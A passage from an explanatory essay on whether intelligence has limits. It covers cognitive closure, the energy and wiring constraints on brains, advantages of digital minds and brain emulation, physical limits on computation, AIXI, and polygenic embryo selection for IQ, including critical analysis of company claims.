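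The philosopher Jerry Fodor extended the argument to every finite mind. He said that any such mind has a built-in structure, so there must be thoughts it can't think. But this applies to machines too, so an artificial mind might be unable to grasp some ideas that we can.

In *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert (2022) asks whether there are questions we can't even conceive of, much as a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of any question. This possibility is more radical than McGinn's, because McGinn can at least state the question he thinks we can't answer. Wolpert points out that all human mathematics and science consists of finite strings of symbols. Such strings may be all anyone needs to describe reality, or they may just be the only form our minds can handle. He thinks we can't currently tell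 which, though he considers ways we might find out.

Finite strings can't describe every mathematical rule. If we had a list of every rule that assigns a whole number to each whole number, with a finite description next to each rule, we could make a new rule from it. For 1, the new rule gives the first rule's answer for 1, plus one; for 2, it gives the second rule's answer for 2, plus one; and so on. The new rule differs from every rule on the list in at least one place, so the list was incomplete. Any other list would fail in the same way, so there are more rules than finite descriptions. Computers also work with finite strings, so they have no advantage over humans in describing the missing rules.

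### Wading through the swamp

Boudry and colleagues think that pessimists like McGinn and Chomsky conflate two kinds of failure. People might be unable to form any accurate theory of some part of the world (representational closure), or they might have an accurate theory that they can't grasp intuitively (imaginative closure).

They illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Hardly anyone claims they can picture one, but its corners are easy to count. A square has four, and a cube has eight because it is like two squares joined together. A tesseract is like two cubes joined together, so it has 16. Four edges meet at each corner, one for each dimension, and each edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Anyone who follows this knows something about tesseracts, even if they can't picture one.

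Quantum mechanics is a harder case, because its basic objects are much further from everyday experience. Physicists partly rely on metaphors. "Entanglement" suggests tangled ropes, and experience with ordinary waves often helps them predict how quantum waves behave. Metaphors can also build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, and Isaac Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired horizontally from the top of a mountain. Beginners have to trust the mathematics, but experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why.

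People can also share the work of understanding. No single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues say that the scientific community does. Each physicist understands a part and knows roughly how it fits with the others, unlike eight billion people doing sums for a language model, who would understand no part of it. So dividing the labour helps if an idea breaks into pieces that someone can grasp, but an idea that made sense only to a mind that held all of it at once would be much harder to share.

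Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago, who might have reasoned that humans could never understand curved space-time because their brains had evolved for slow, medium-sized objects. They would have been wrong, although our biology has hardly changed since. The story is a good warning against deciding too early that something is beyond human understanding, but it can't show that people will understand everything. We can list the hard ideas that people eventually understood, but not the ones that nobody has ever thought of.

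They expect that, if human knowledge does have a limit, progress will slow as each advance takes more effort than the last, with no point at which it becomes impossible. This seems more plausible than a sudden stop, but it is a much weaker claim than Deutsch's. They accept that some theories may be accurate but incomprehensible to everyone, and don't rule out that inquiry will stop one day.

Minds on a higher level could also exist if some ideas were extremely hard for humans to reach but not impossible. If people needed a million years of effort to reach an idea that another mind could reach in an afternoon, we wouldn't be closed to it in McGinn's sense. But the other mind could still do something that we couldn't do with any practical amount of time and effort.

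### Can a mind find its own limits?

Deutsch's claim covers every explanation, so a single exception would refute it, and the teaching test for comprehension could supply one. If a machine's idea kept yielding correct predictions but the people it taught never learned to apply it, even with any computer they liked, that would be serious evidence against the claim. Deutsch could reply that they needed more time, but he would then have to say how much, because no failure so far can contradict a claim about what people could understand in unlimited time. Experts can't yet explain some machine-written proofs, but they may be able to later.

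An explanation of consciousness that people could understand and test would refute McGinn's claim. Chomsky's is harder to refute, because he says only that there are some mysteries. However many problems people solve, there could always be another that they can't solve.

*The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* suggests that if we could identify the limits of our minds from within, we could set aside the questions beyond them. But Boudry and colleagues doubt that anyone could know enough to do this. To be sure that we will never understand consciousness, McGinn would have to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works, and why the two don't match, even though consciousness is supposedly beyond us. They also think he would have to show that no combination of tools, including tools nobody has invented, could bring us closer to an answer.

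This may ask too much of him. People can sometimes prove that a limit exists without seeing what lies beyond it, as in the argument about lists of rules. Someone with an exact description of how humans form concepts might be able to prove that we are closed to something without being able to say what. Nobody has such a description, and Deutsch doubts that one would help. He says that nobody could use a true thinker's initial state to prove what it will never think, except by running it. If he is right, we might be unable to prove that we are closed to something even if we are.

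Cognitive closure, a mind's inability to grasp certain concepts, is much easier to establish from outside that mind. We can tell that dogs cannot grasp prime numbers because we have the concept and can watch them fail to learn it. A more capable mind might be able to identify our limits in the same way.

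## What limits intelligence in brains and in computers?

A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on food and send signals along living cells, while a computer can fill a warehouse and draw as much power as a town. Human intelligence could therefore be close to the limit for brains like ours but still far below the limit for minds in general.

### Why not grow a bigger brain?

Energy is the most obvious constraint on brains. An adult's brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a newborn's uses about 60%, as Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) report in *The Wisdom of Nature*. According to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, there is good evidence that in large-brained apes and humans, the energy a mother can supply early on limits how large her offspring's brain becomes.

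By a typical estimate, an adult brain uses 20 watts, or only about 400 kilocalories a day. Doubling that would require about four more bananas a day, which could be fatal in a famine but hardly matters where food is plentiful. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, reports that energy and heat alone probably wouldn't stop the brain from growing until it was at least ten times its present size.

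Birth also constrains brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis, which can't widen much without making it harder for her to walk. Hofman doubts that this sets the limit, because a brain can do more of its growing after birth. Such late growth used to be riskier, since it meant a longer helpless childhood. Caesarean sections have also made large heads less dangerous.

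Hofman thinks the main problem is wiring. Linking every unit in a network to every other would take far too many connections, so the human cortex links each small module to only about a thousand others. A signal can still get from one module to another in about two steps. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of larger brains. White matter, which consists mainly of long-distance nerve fibres, fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. Under Hofman's model, it would fill about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain, roughly twice the size of ours.

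Longer wires also mean longer delays. In a brain with twice the volume, distances are about 26% greater, so signals have to travel 26% faster to arrive as quickly as before. The speed of a nerve fibre with an insulating sheath is roughly proportional to its width. Each fibre would have to be 26% longer and 26% wider, and would take up twice the space. If the brain also had twice as many of these fibres, they would need four times the space, but the brain would have only twice as much. Real brains compromise by making fewer connections or accepting some delay. Neurons can't shrink indefinitely to make room, because the channels that carry their signals sometimes open at random, and in a very thin fibre this can set off a false signal.

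Hofman estimates that a primate brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, or two to three times the present human volume. In his model, the deeper parts of the brain are largest at roughly this size. Beyond it, the cortex and its wiring leave less room for them, and at about 8,750 cm³ there would be no room for anything but cortex. The model predicts only volumes, so treating the point where the deeper parts are largest as the peak of intelligence requires a further assumption.

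He also cites a model by Cochrane and colleagues, in which the human brain processes information 20–30% below the optimum and would reach it at about twice its current volume. That would raise its capacity by between a quarter and two-fifths, a modest gain, but nobody knows how much it would increase intelligence. Brain size accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in human cognitive ability, based on the correlation of about 0.33 that Bostrom and Sandberg give.

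Hofman concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, but he assumes that brains keep their present design. He doesn't rule out new structures or more specialised regions. His figures give more support to the claim that growth alone wouldn't help much than to the claim that no brain could be much better than ours.

### Too much of a good thing

Brains also face trade-offs unrelated to size, such as how long to concentrate on one task before switching to another. Suppose a student sits an exam with more questions than she can finish. On each one she earns five marks in the first minute, three in the second, one in the third and none after that, and she needs a minute to get started on the next question. She averages 2.7 marks a minute if she moves on after two minutes but only 1.8 if she stays for four, so a drug that made her more persistent could easily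 lower her score.

Experiments with real drugs fit this pattern. In one, modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped low scorers on a word-association task but made high scorers do worse. The high scorers may already have been close to the best balance between sticking with an idea and dropping it.

An improvement in one ability can also harm another. The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria described a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit. He had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression, so each face kept looking different to him. He is only one case, but there is also evidence from ordinary people. People with large working memories do better on many tests, but they are more likely to miss their own name when someone says it in a conversation they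 are trying to ignore.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, so these trade-offs can't be the whole explanation. If every gain in one ability caused an equal loss in another, the scores wouldn't rise together. The trade-offs still make it unlikely that a single adjustment would improve every ability at once.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg think anyone who proposes to enhance people should explain why we haven't already evolved more intelligence if it would be useful. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Evolution produced the brain, which is far more complex than anything engineers have built, so we should be suspicious of a simple improvement that didn't evolve.

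A slightly larger brain might have done our ancestors more harm than good, because food was scarce and births were dangerous. Now that conditions have changed, the same brain could be a net benefit. Bostrom and Sandberg tentatively endorse the idea of prolonging brain growth in infancy, if someone found a safe way to do it.

Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more descendants, which aren't always the traits we value. A woman who proves a great theorem but has no children is a failure by that standard, so we shouldn't expect selection to have made people as good at mathematics as they could be.

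Finally, natural selection may be unable to make some improvements. No animal grows copper wires, although copper carries signals far faster than nerves do. An engineer with a supply of copper can use it without being better at design than natural selection.

Bostrom and Sandberg don't claim that these answers justify every enhancement. A stimulant that lets people sleep less would be harmless if sleep served only to save energy, but sleep has other functions that nobody fully understands. Any proposed change to the human genome faces the same challenge. Their answers show that the absence of cleverer humans is weak evidence of a limit on intelligence, since evolution may have stopped where it did because food was scarce.

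### What computers have that brains don't

Engineers who build a mind from scratch can avoid many of these constraints. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run through two billion cycles, about ten million times as many. Light can carry messages within a computer about a million times as fast as nerves carry them within a brain.

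Computers don't necessarily think ten million times as fast, because brains do so much at once. A human brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions where neurons pass on signals. Hofman reports that the brain's energy supply can support an average of only about seven signals a second per fibre. At that rate, the synapses would pass on at least 700 trillion signals every second. One processor handling one signal per tick would take four days to process one second of this activity. Computers can catch up by using many processors, but then they need a lot of space and power too.

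Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow as computers improve. The simplest are speed of thought and speed of communication. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a 90,000-word book, while today's language models can take in several books in seconds. Extra processors can also speed up thinking by running each step faster or exploring many possibilities at once. Memory is another advantage. People can keep only a handful of items in mind, while existing models have memorised large parts of the internet.

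The other three exist because a digital mind is a file. It can pause, move to a better computer and carry on, whereas a brain can't leave its skull. It can also make perfect copies of itself, including everything it has learned. If training one geologist takes 15 years, training a thousand takes 15,000 person-years, but a program would need to learn geology only once. A thousand copies could then each spend a day at a different mine and pool what they had learned, giving each copy almost three years' experience by evening.

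This last advantage is limited because second-hand experience can be worse than first-hand experience. A recording of someone's choices doesn't always show what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Copies can share their raw learning signals directly, but only if they are still very similar to one another.

The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggests that slow communication may even have helped us. People can't transmit everything they know, so they have to form general ideas and summarise. A machine that can send all its data to another machine might never need to. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to learn at least some of our abstractions from training on human writing, though the researchers aren't sure this is enough.

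### The same mind, a thousand times faster

Whole-brain emulation would be the cleanest way to exceed human performance. An emulation is a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts this with a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on a woman's diary might write just as she does, but if asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

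If an emulation of a good chemist reproduced everything that mattered in her brain, it would be as good at chemistry as she is, even if nobody understood how she did it. On hardware a thousand times as fast, it would live through a year in under nine hours and a forty-year career in about two weeks. It could also copy itself and work on many problems at once. The emulation might never have an idea that was beyond the chemist, so this is an example of speed and collective superintelligence, not quality superintelligence. But it shows that human performance isn't the limit, provided that computers can reproduce what brains do and run the result faster.

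Nobody is close to testing this on a human. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a few small animals, including adult fruit flies and *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a summary of the same work, the largest densely mapped piece of a mouse's brain is a cubic millimetre, or about 0.2% of the whole. The largest piece of a human brain is about the same size, which is 0.00007% of the whole.

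Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping all the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *Building Brains on a Computer*, published by Asimov Press and written by one of the same authors, argues that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. If those methods worked as well on a much larger brain, mapping a human brain would cost around $120 billion.

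A wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection affects the next neuron or how that changes with experience, so researchers who want to emulate a brain also need to record it at work. Nobody has recorded every signal from nearly all the neurons of any animal at once. Even in the worm, researchers have recorded only about half of the neurons at single-cell resolution. It is also unclear how much biological detail an emulation needs. It might have to include hormones, the glial cells that surround neurons, or features nobody has thought to measure.

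Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale brain model would need about 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. Large supercomputers of the mid-2020s managed very roughly 60 billion operations per joule, so the model would use about 170 megawatts, more than eight million times as much power as a brain. Those supercomputers could not come close to running it a thousand times as fast. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

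In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. It also planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the brain model came from research published in 2024, and that Eon had not released the new part, the connection to the body.

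Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed why lifelike movement is weak evidence that a simulated brain is accurate. They connected the wiring diagram of a worm to the virtual body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs, because the training had made up for the wrong brain.

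In September, after the release of a map of the male fly's central nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, said that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't run the whole loop from sensing to moving. The virtual fly that seemed to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had trained on a single song and failed on others. A better test would be to switch off particular neurons in real flies and see whether the model had predicted what they would do.

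### What no mind can escape

Suppose a chemist could think a thousand times as fast as before. Developing a new material used to take her ten years, nine spent thinking and one waiting for experiments. The thinking now takes just over three days, but the experiments still take a year, so she finishes about ten times as fast. Thinking a million times as fast would save only a few more days. She could skip some experiments by simulating them, but only if she already knew enough to simulate them accurately.

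Distance would be a bigger problem for a mind that thought a thousand times faster than ours. Nothing can travel faster than light, so a message to the far side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which would feel to such a mind like more than two minutes. If the mind were spread across several continents, messages between its own parts would be delayed in the same way, and it would have to either think more slowly or let those parts think separately.

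Energy also limits computing. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. The brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second. That could power the 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second of a human-scale emulation, as long as each operation erases no more than about 700 bits. So physics may allow an emulation to use as little power as a brain, though today's computers are still far from this limit. An emulation that did a thousand times as much thinking, and erased as many bits per thought, would still need a thousand times the power. Computers that erased nothing could avoid this limit in principle, but nobody knows how to build a practical one on that scale.

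Other physical limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation is about 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram of matter.

More intelligence can't make up for missing information either. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. If a superintelligence measured the atmosphere a thousand times as precisely as we do, its forecasts would stay useful for only about 20 days longer than ours, however well it used the data.

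Some problems also grow too fast for any computer. If each extra item doubles the length of a search, a mind a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. But Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often describe the worst case. For example, a delivery company can make do with a route through a hundred towns that is nearly as short as the best one, and it can find such a route without checking every possibility.

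Some questions have no general method of solution. Suppose a program could always tell whether any other program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a second program that runs this checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so it can't exist. Kurt Gödel proved a related result, that any consistent system of axioms that a computer could list, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. These results apply to future computers as much as to today's, so they don't show how much better than humans a machine could be.

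### The best agent that nobody can build

The theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. AIXI starts with every computer program that could describe its environment and gives shorter ones more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit. After each observation, it lowers the weight of the programs that predicted something else. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward under these weights.

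Suppose a machine has two levers and only two possible descriptions. In the first, which takes 3 bits, the left lever always pays. In the second, which takes 8 bits, the left lever pays four times and the right lever pays after that. After four wins on the left, both descriptions still fit, but the shorter one has 32 times the weight, so AIXI pulls the left lever again. If AIXI loses, it drops the shorter description and switches to the right lever. AIXI doesn't need a separate rule for curiosity, because it tries something new whenever the information is likely to be worth the reward it gives up.

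AIXI has the best average score, but a specialist can still beat it in a particular environment. For example, if only one lever on a machine gives a reward, an agent that happens to start with that lever can outscore AIXI.

Nobody can build AIXI, because some of the programs on its list never finish and there is no general way to tell which. Programmers can write approximations that consider only short programs and stop them after a fixed time. These improve with more computing power, but trying every program soon becomes infeasible, because there are about 2,000 programs of up to 10 bits and more than 10<sup>30</sup> of up to 100 bits.

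### How much room is there above us?

Human intelligence is very unlikely to be a ceiling for all minds. Carlsmith says our abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", and the physical limits support this claim. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible mind were exactly as good as a primate brain that evolved on scarce food and had to fit through the pelvis at birth. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to stop at or near the human level, at least if we count groups of AI systems working together. The main objection is that computers can't do what brains do, but machines already outperform people at many tasks that used to require a brain.

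None of this shows how far above humans a practical mind could go. AIXI doesn't help much, because nobody knows how high humans would score on its scale or how closely a real machine could approach it. Hardware doesn't settle the question either, because the value of extra computing power depends on the task. With a million times as much, a mind could add up a list a million times as long in the same time. But it could handle only about 20 more items in a search that doubles with each item, and it would do no better at noughts and crosses, where a careful child can already force a draw. Most problems people care about combine these kinds of task in unknown proportions. Each improvement to an AI system may also be harder than the last.

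Genewein and colleagues admit that the known limits don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. As far as anyone knows, neither would break a law of physics. But a cure for ageing might depend on thousands of interactions in the body that no one has measured, and on trials that take decades because people age slowly.

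## Could biological descendants of humans become more intelligent?

Humans are still evolving. If people with a genetic tendency towards higher intelligence had more children than others, average intelligence would slowly rise without anyone planning it. Parents and scientists might be able to speed this up by choosing which genes a child inherits.

### Ten thousand years of selection

Geneticists can read DNA from Bronze Age bones and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, which are places where people's DNA differs. To build one for intelligence, researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of living people and estimate how much each variant tends to raise or lower the result. For example, one variant might add a tenth of an IQ point, and another might subtract a twentieth.

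Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, calculated genetic scores for 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. The average genetic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by about 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, and most of the rise happened before about 2,000 years ago. Migration can also change a population's average, so they looked for trends that ancestry alone didn't predict.

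The rise of 0.74 standard deviations was in a polygenic score, and such scores explain only about 5% of the differences in test results. One standard deviation of such a score corresponds to about 3.4 IQ points, so the rise predicts a gain of about 2.5 points, whereas a rise of 0.74 standard deviations in IQ itself would be 11 points. The true genetic change could have been larger, because the score misses most of the genetic variants that affect intelligence.

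It is also unclear which traits selection favoured, since there were no intelligence tests and hardly any schools. Many of the same variants are associated with a lower risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes, such as high body fat, so their benefit may have had little to do with thinking. Akbari and colleagues found no trend in the score for brain volume.

More recently, selection has sometimes gone the other way. The geneticist Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) studied Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990 and found that the average genetic score for years of schooling fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. In the ancient DNA, the schooling score rose by 0.63 standard deviations over ten thousand years. The two studies used different scores, so the comparison is rough, but a decline at the Icelandic rate would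 cancel that rise in about 600 years.

The decline may not last that long. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* describes several countries in which education was associated with having more children among one sex and fewer among the other. Patterns like these depend on when people marry, work and study, which can change within a lifetime.

### Higher scores without better genes

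Test scores have changed much faster than genes. In many industrial countries, average IQ scores rose by roughly three points per decade for much of the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. Because of it, test-makers have to keep resetting the average score to 100.

IQ scores can't mean the same thing today as they did a century ago. Average scores have risen by thirty points in that time, so by today's standards the average person of a hundred years ago would score about 70, which is around the threshold for a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Yet those people ran farms, courts and railways.

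A test result depends partly on ability and partly on familiarity with the kind of question. Flynn's example was a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. Someone who knows both animals from hunting might say that you use dogs to catch rabbits, and get no marks. Someone who learned to classify animals at school says that both are mammals and gets full marks, but may be no better at reasoning. The gains in scores were largest on abstract puzzles and questions about similarities, and much smaller on vocabulary and arithmetic. A general rise in ability should have improved all of them. Some of the gains may still reflect a real rise in ability, since children became healthier, ate better and stayed at school longer.

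In some countries, including Norway, scores later began to fall. The economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) examined Norwegian conscripts' test results and found both the rise and the fall when they compared brothers. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which parents had more children can't explain the pattern. The fall in Norway is therefore not a sign that the genetic trend found in Iceland has started to lower intelligence.

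### Picking one embryo out of ten

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and have to choose which to implant first. They could choose the one with the highest polygenic score for intelligence. The average benefit over choosing at random is

$$\text{expected gain} = E_n \times \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predicted trait among sibling embryos, in IQ points. $E_n$ is the highest of $n$ random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaged over many batches. It is about 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

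In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) considered a perfect genetic predictor, with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos from the same parents. This value follows if genes account for half of the variation in IQ. The variance of IQ is 15², or 225, so the genetic part is 112.5. The genetic variance among full siblings is half of that, or 56.25, which has a square root of 7.5. The best of ten embryos would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 11.5 points.

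Real predictors are much worse. If a score explains a share $r^2$ of the variance, $\sigma$ shrinks to $15\sqrt{r^2/2}$. Measuring $r^2$ within families is important because a score can predict IQ in the general population for reasons that don't help parents choose. For example, a variant that does nothing to the brain might be common in a wealthy region with good schools. Siblings grow up in the same home, so a difference between their scores can't reflect differences in regional wealth or schooling.

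*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the within-family accuracy of a 2022 score at 4.9% and estimates that no score based on common variants could exceed about 14%. The formula gives these average gains in IQ points:

| Variance the score explains | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% (2022 score) | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 |
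| 14% (estimated ceiling) | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 12.9 |
| 50% (perfect predictor) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Choosing from more embryos soon stops helping much, since a hundred times as many only about doubles the gain. Improving the genetic score used to choose them helps more, but it must explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, checked this kind of calculation by simulation. They paired the genomes of real adults at random, generated ten artificial embryos for each of 500 pairs, and ranked them with a score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ. The top embryo's predicted IQ was about 3 points above the average of its batch. With five embryos, a typical number for one IVF cycle, the difference was about 2.5 points.

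These are averages, and an individual child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues consider an optimistic case in which the score explains 15% of the variance. For average parents with ten embryos, the chosen child would have a 95% chance of an IQ between 88 and 125, and about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100. They also looked at 28 large families with adult children. The child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest, although height is much easier to predict than IQ.

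Patients may also lose some of the gain because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that selecting among ten embryos with a 2016 polygenic score would have gained about 3 IQ points before such losses, but only 0.4 to 0.7 points for real patients after them.

### What the companies claim

Parents can already pay Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight or Nucleus Genomics to score their embryos, though the companies don't all score the same traits. Herasight offers predictions of height, longevity and IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026).

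Nucleus began scoring embryos in 2025 and advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby". In September 2026, its founder announced that a new model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. But parents who don't buy the test wouldn't deliberately choose the worst embryo, so an average one is a better baseline. The company estimates the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five, still roughly double what Karavani and colleagues found.

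Nucleus says its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. With that value, the formula gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the company's arithmetic is consistent. The figure can exceed the 14% ceiling because Nucleus adjusted it for measurement error in the test, a verbal and numerical reasoning test taken by volunteers in the UK Biobank health study. If only 60% of the variation in that test's results reflects lasting differences between people, a score that explains 19% of the variation in ability would explain about 11% of the variation in results, which is below the ceiling. The adjustment makes sense in principle, since parents care about ability rather than one day's result. But it raises the estimated gain by almost 30%, and it assumes that one short test measures what parents mean by intelligence.

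The National Advertising Division, which reviews advertisements for the American advertising industry, was not persuaded that parents could rely on the ranking. It recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service could accurately identify the smartest embryo, and Nucleus said it would appeal. Even a correct estimate of the average gain wouldn't show that the service can do this, because the top-scoring embryo can be smarter than average in most batches without often being the smartest.

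Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* claims that the company's predictors work within families and are the best on the market. Within-family tests are the right evidence, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains why they are especially important for companies that compare siblings. But these results come from siblings who are now adults, not from selected embryos, and nobody can yet compare the IQs of adults who were selected as embryos using such predictors with those of a control group.

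Some evidence also suggests that researchers don't fully understand what the scores measure. One analysis of UK Biobank data found that variants associated with higher scores in people who carried them tended to be associated with lower scores in people whose parents carried them but who had not inherited them (a correlation of −0.59). *Science fictions* treats this as a probable sign of unknown distortions in the data, since it is hard to see why the same variants would help a child and make parents worse at raising one.

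Even a small average gain can matter at the extremes. If a whole population gained 7 IQ points and its spread stayed the same, the share with an IQ above 145 would more than quadruple, from about 1.3 to 5.7 people per thousand. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Stephen Hsu, a physicist and co-founder of Genomic Prediction, on a tool that triples a child's chance of getting into MIT. A pitch like that could be true even if the tool added only a few points on average, though admissions officers don't consider only IQ.

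### Adding up thousands of variants

One round of selection can use only the genetic variants that two parents have. *Iterated embryo selection* would remove that limit. Scientists would create embryos from a diverse group of donors, pick those with the highest predicted intelligence, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make the next batch. They could repeat this many times before implanting an embryo, so a dozen generations might take a year or so instead of three centuries.

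If each round gained 3.6 points, ten rounds would gain 36. In practice, the gains would shrink as the embryos differed in fewer variants. The score would also become less accurate. Many of the variants in it are only markers that people tend to inherit with the variants that affect the brain, and each round of reproduction shuffles the DNA and can separate the two.

Biologists have bred mice using eggs made from stem cells, but according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, doing this reliably in humans will probably require fundamental breakthroughs. Making eggs from stem cells would help even without repeated rounds of selection, because a couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom thought that ordinary embryo selection would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable "very large changes".

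Gene editing would change the variants directly. A few children have already been born from edited embryos, but raising intelligence would take far more edits than anyone has safely made. Editors would also have to find the variants that affect the brain, because changing a marker that is only inherited alongside them does nothing. Parents who select whole embryos don't need to know which variant matters, because they get the marker and its neighbours together.

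Hsu estimated in 2014 that around 10,000 genetic variants account for most of the genetic variation in intelligence, and that their effects mostly add together. He argued that these small effects could add up to an intelligence far beyond that of anyone who has ever lived.

A simple model shows why he expected so much. Suppose 10,000 places in the genome each have a better and a worse version, equally common and equal in effect. Everyone has two copies of each place, so the average person has 10,000 better copies out of 20,000. If chance determines each copy independently, the standard deviation is only about 71 copies. If genes account for half of the variation in IQ, each better copy adds 0.15 points. Someone whose genes alone raised their IQ to 145 would have about 10,300 better copies, just over half. A person with all 20,000 would be 141 genetic standard deviations above the mean, with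 a predicted IQ of about 1,600 in this model.

That number has no meaning as an IQ, for the reasons given at the start, but the argument doesn't depend on the IQ scale. The human population carries far more favorable genetic variants than any one person has inherited. Breeders have used the same kind of variation in chickens to produce birds that grow to several times the weight that meat chickens reached at the same age in the 1950s.

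### Where the sum could go wrong

The model assumes that a variant that helps an ordinary person would help just as much in someone who already had thousands of similar variants. Geneticists find that adding up the effects of variants works well within the normal range, but this is weak evidence about what happens far outside it.

Suppose the true gain from being *x* genetic standard deviations above average is 10*x* − 0.1*x*² IQ points. At three standard deviations, the second term subtracts less than one point from a gain of 30, so researchers could easily miss it in data from ordinary people. At 50, it subtracts half of the 500 points that simple addition predicts. At 100, it subtracts all 1,000, and the person is no more intelligent than average. Nobody knows whether the real relationship follows a curve like this.

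There are biological reasons to expect some bend. For example, two variants might each help neurons form more connections, but together produce too many. Larger brains also run into the limits of energy and wiring described earlier. The chickens give reason for caution as well as encouragement, because fast-growing breeds often have trouble with their legs and hearts.

Variants can also affect several traits at once. AFHU, an American charity that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, noted in a press release about Karavani's study that the variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia. A weak link like this might hardly matter when choosing among five embryos, but could become dangerous after a change of thirty standard deviations. Other side effects could be beneficial, as with the variants linked to both higher test scores and a lower risk of diabetes. Selecting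 for health and intelligence together would avoid some of the harm, but would slow progress on each.

Hsu has a reasonable explanation for why evolution hasn't already spread all the better gene variants to everyone. New, slightly harmful mutations keep appearing, and natural selection removes them slowly when each one makes very little difference. If most of the genetic variation in intelligence comes from such mutations, removing them might improve the brain without upsetting a delicate balance. This makes a gain of a few standard deviations more plausible than the sceptics allow. But a gain of a hundred standard deviations would require almost every genetic effect to keep adding up in a kind of person nobody has ever observed.

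### Should parents choose?

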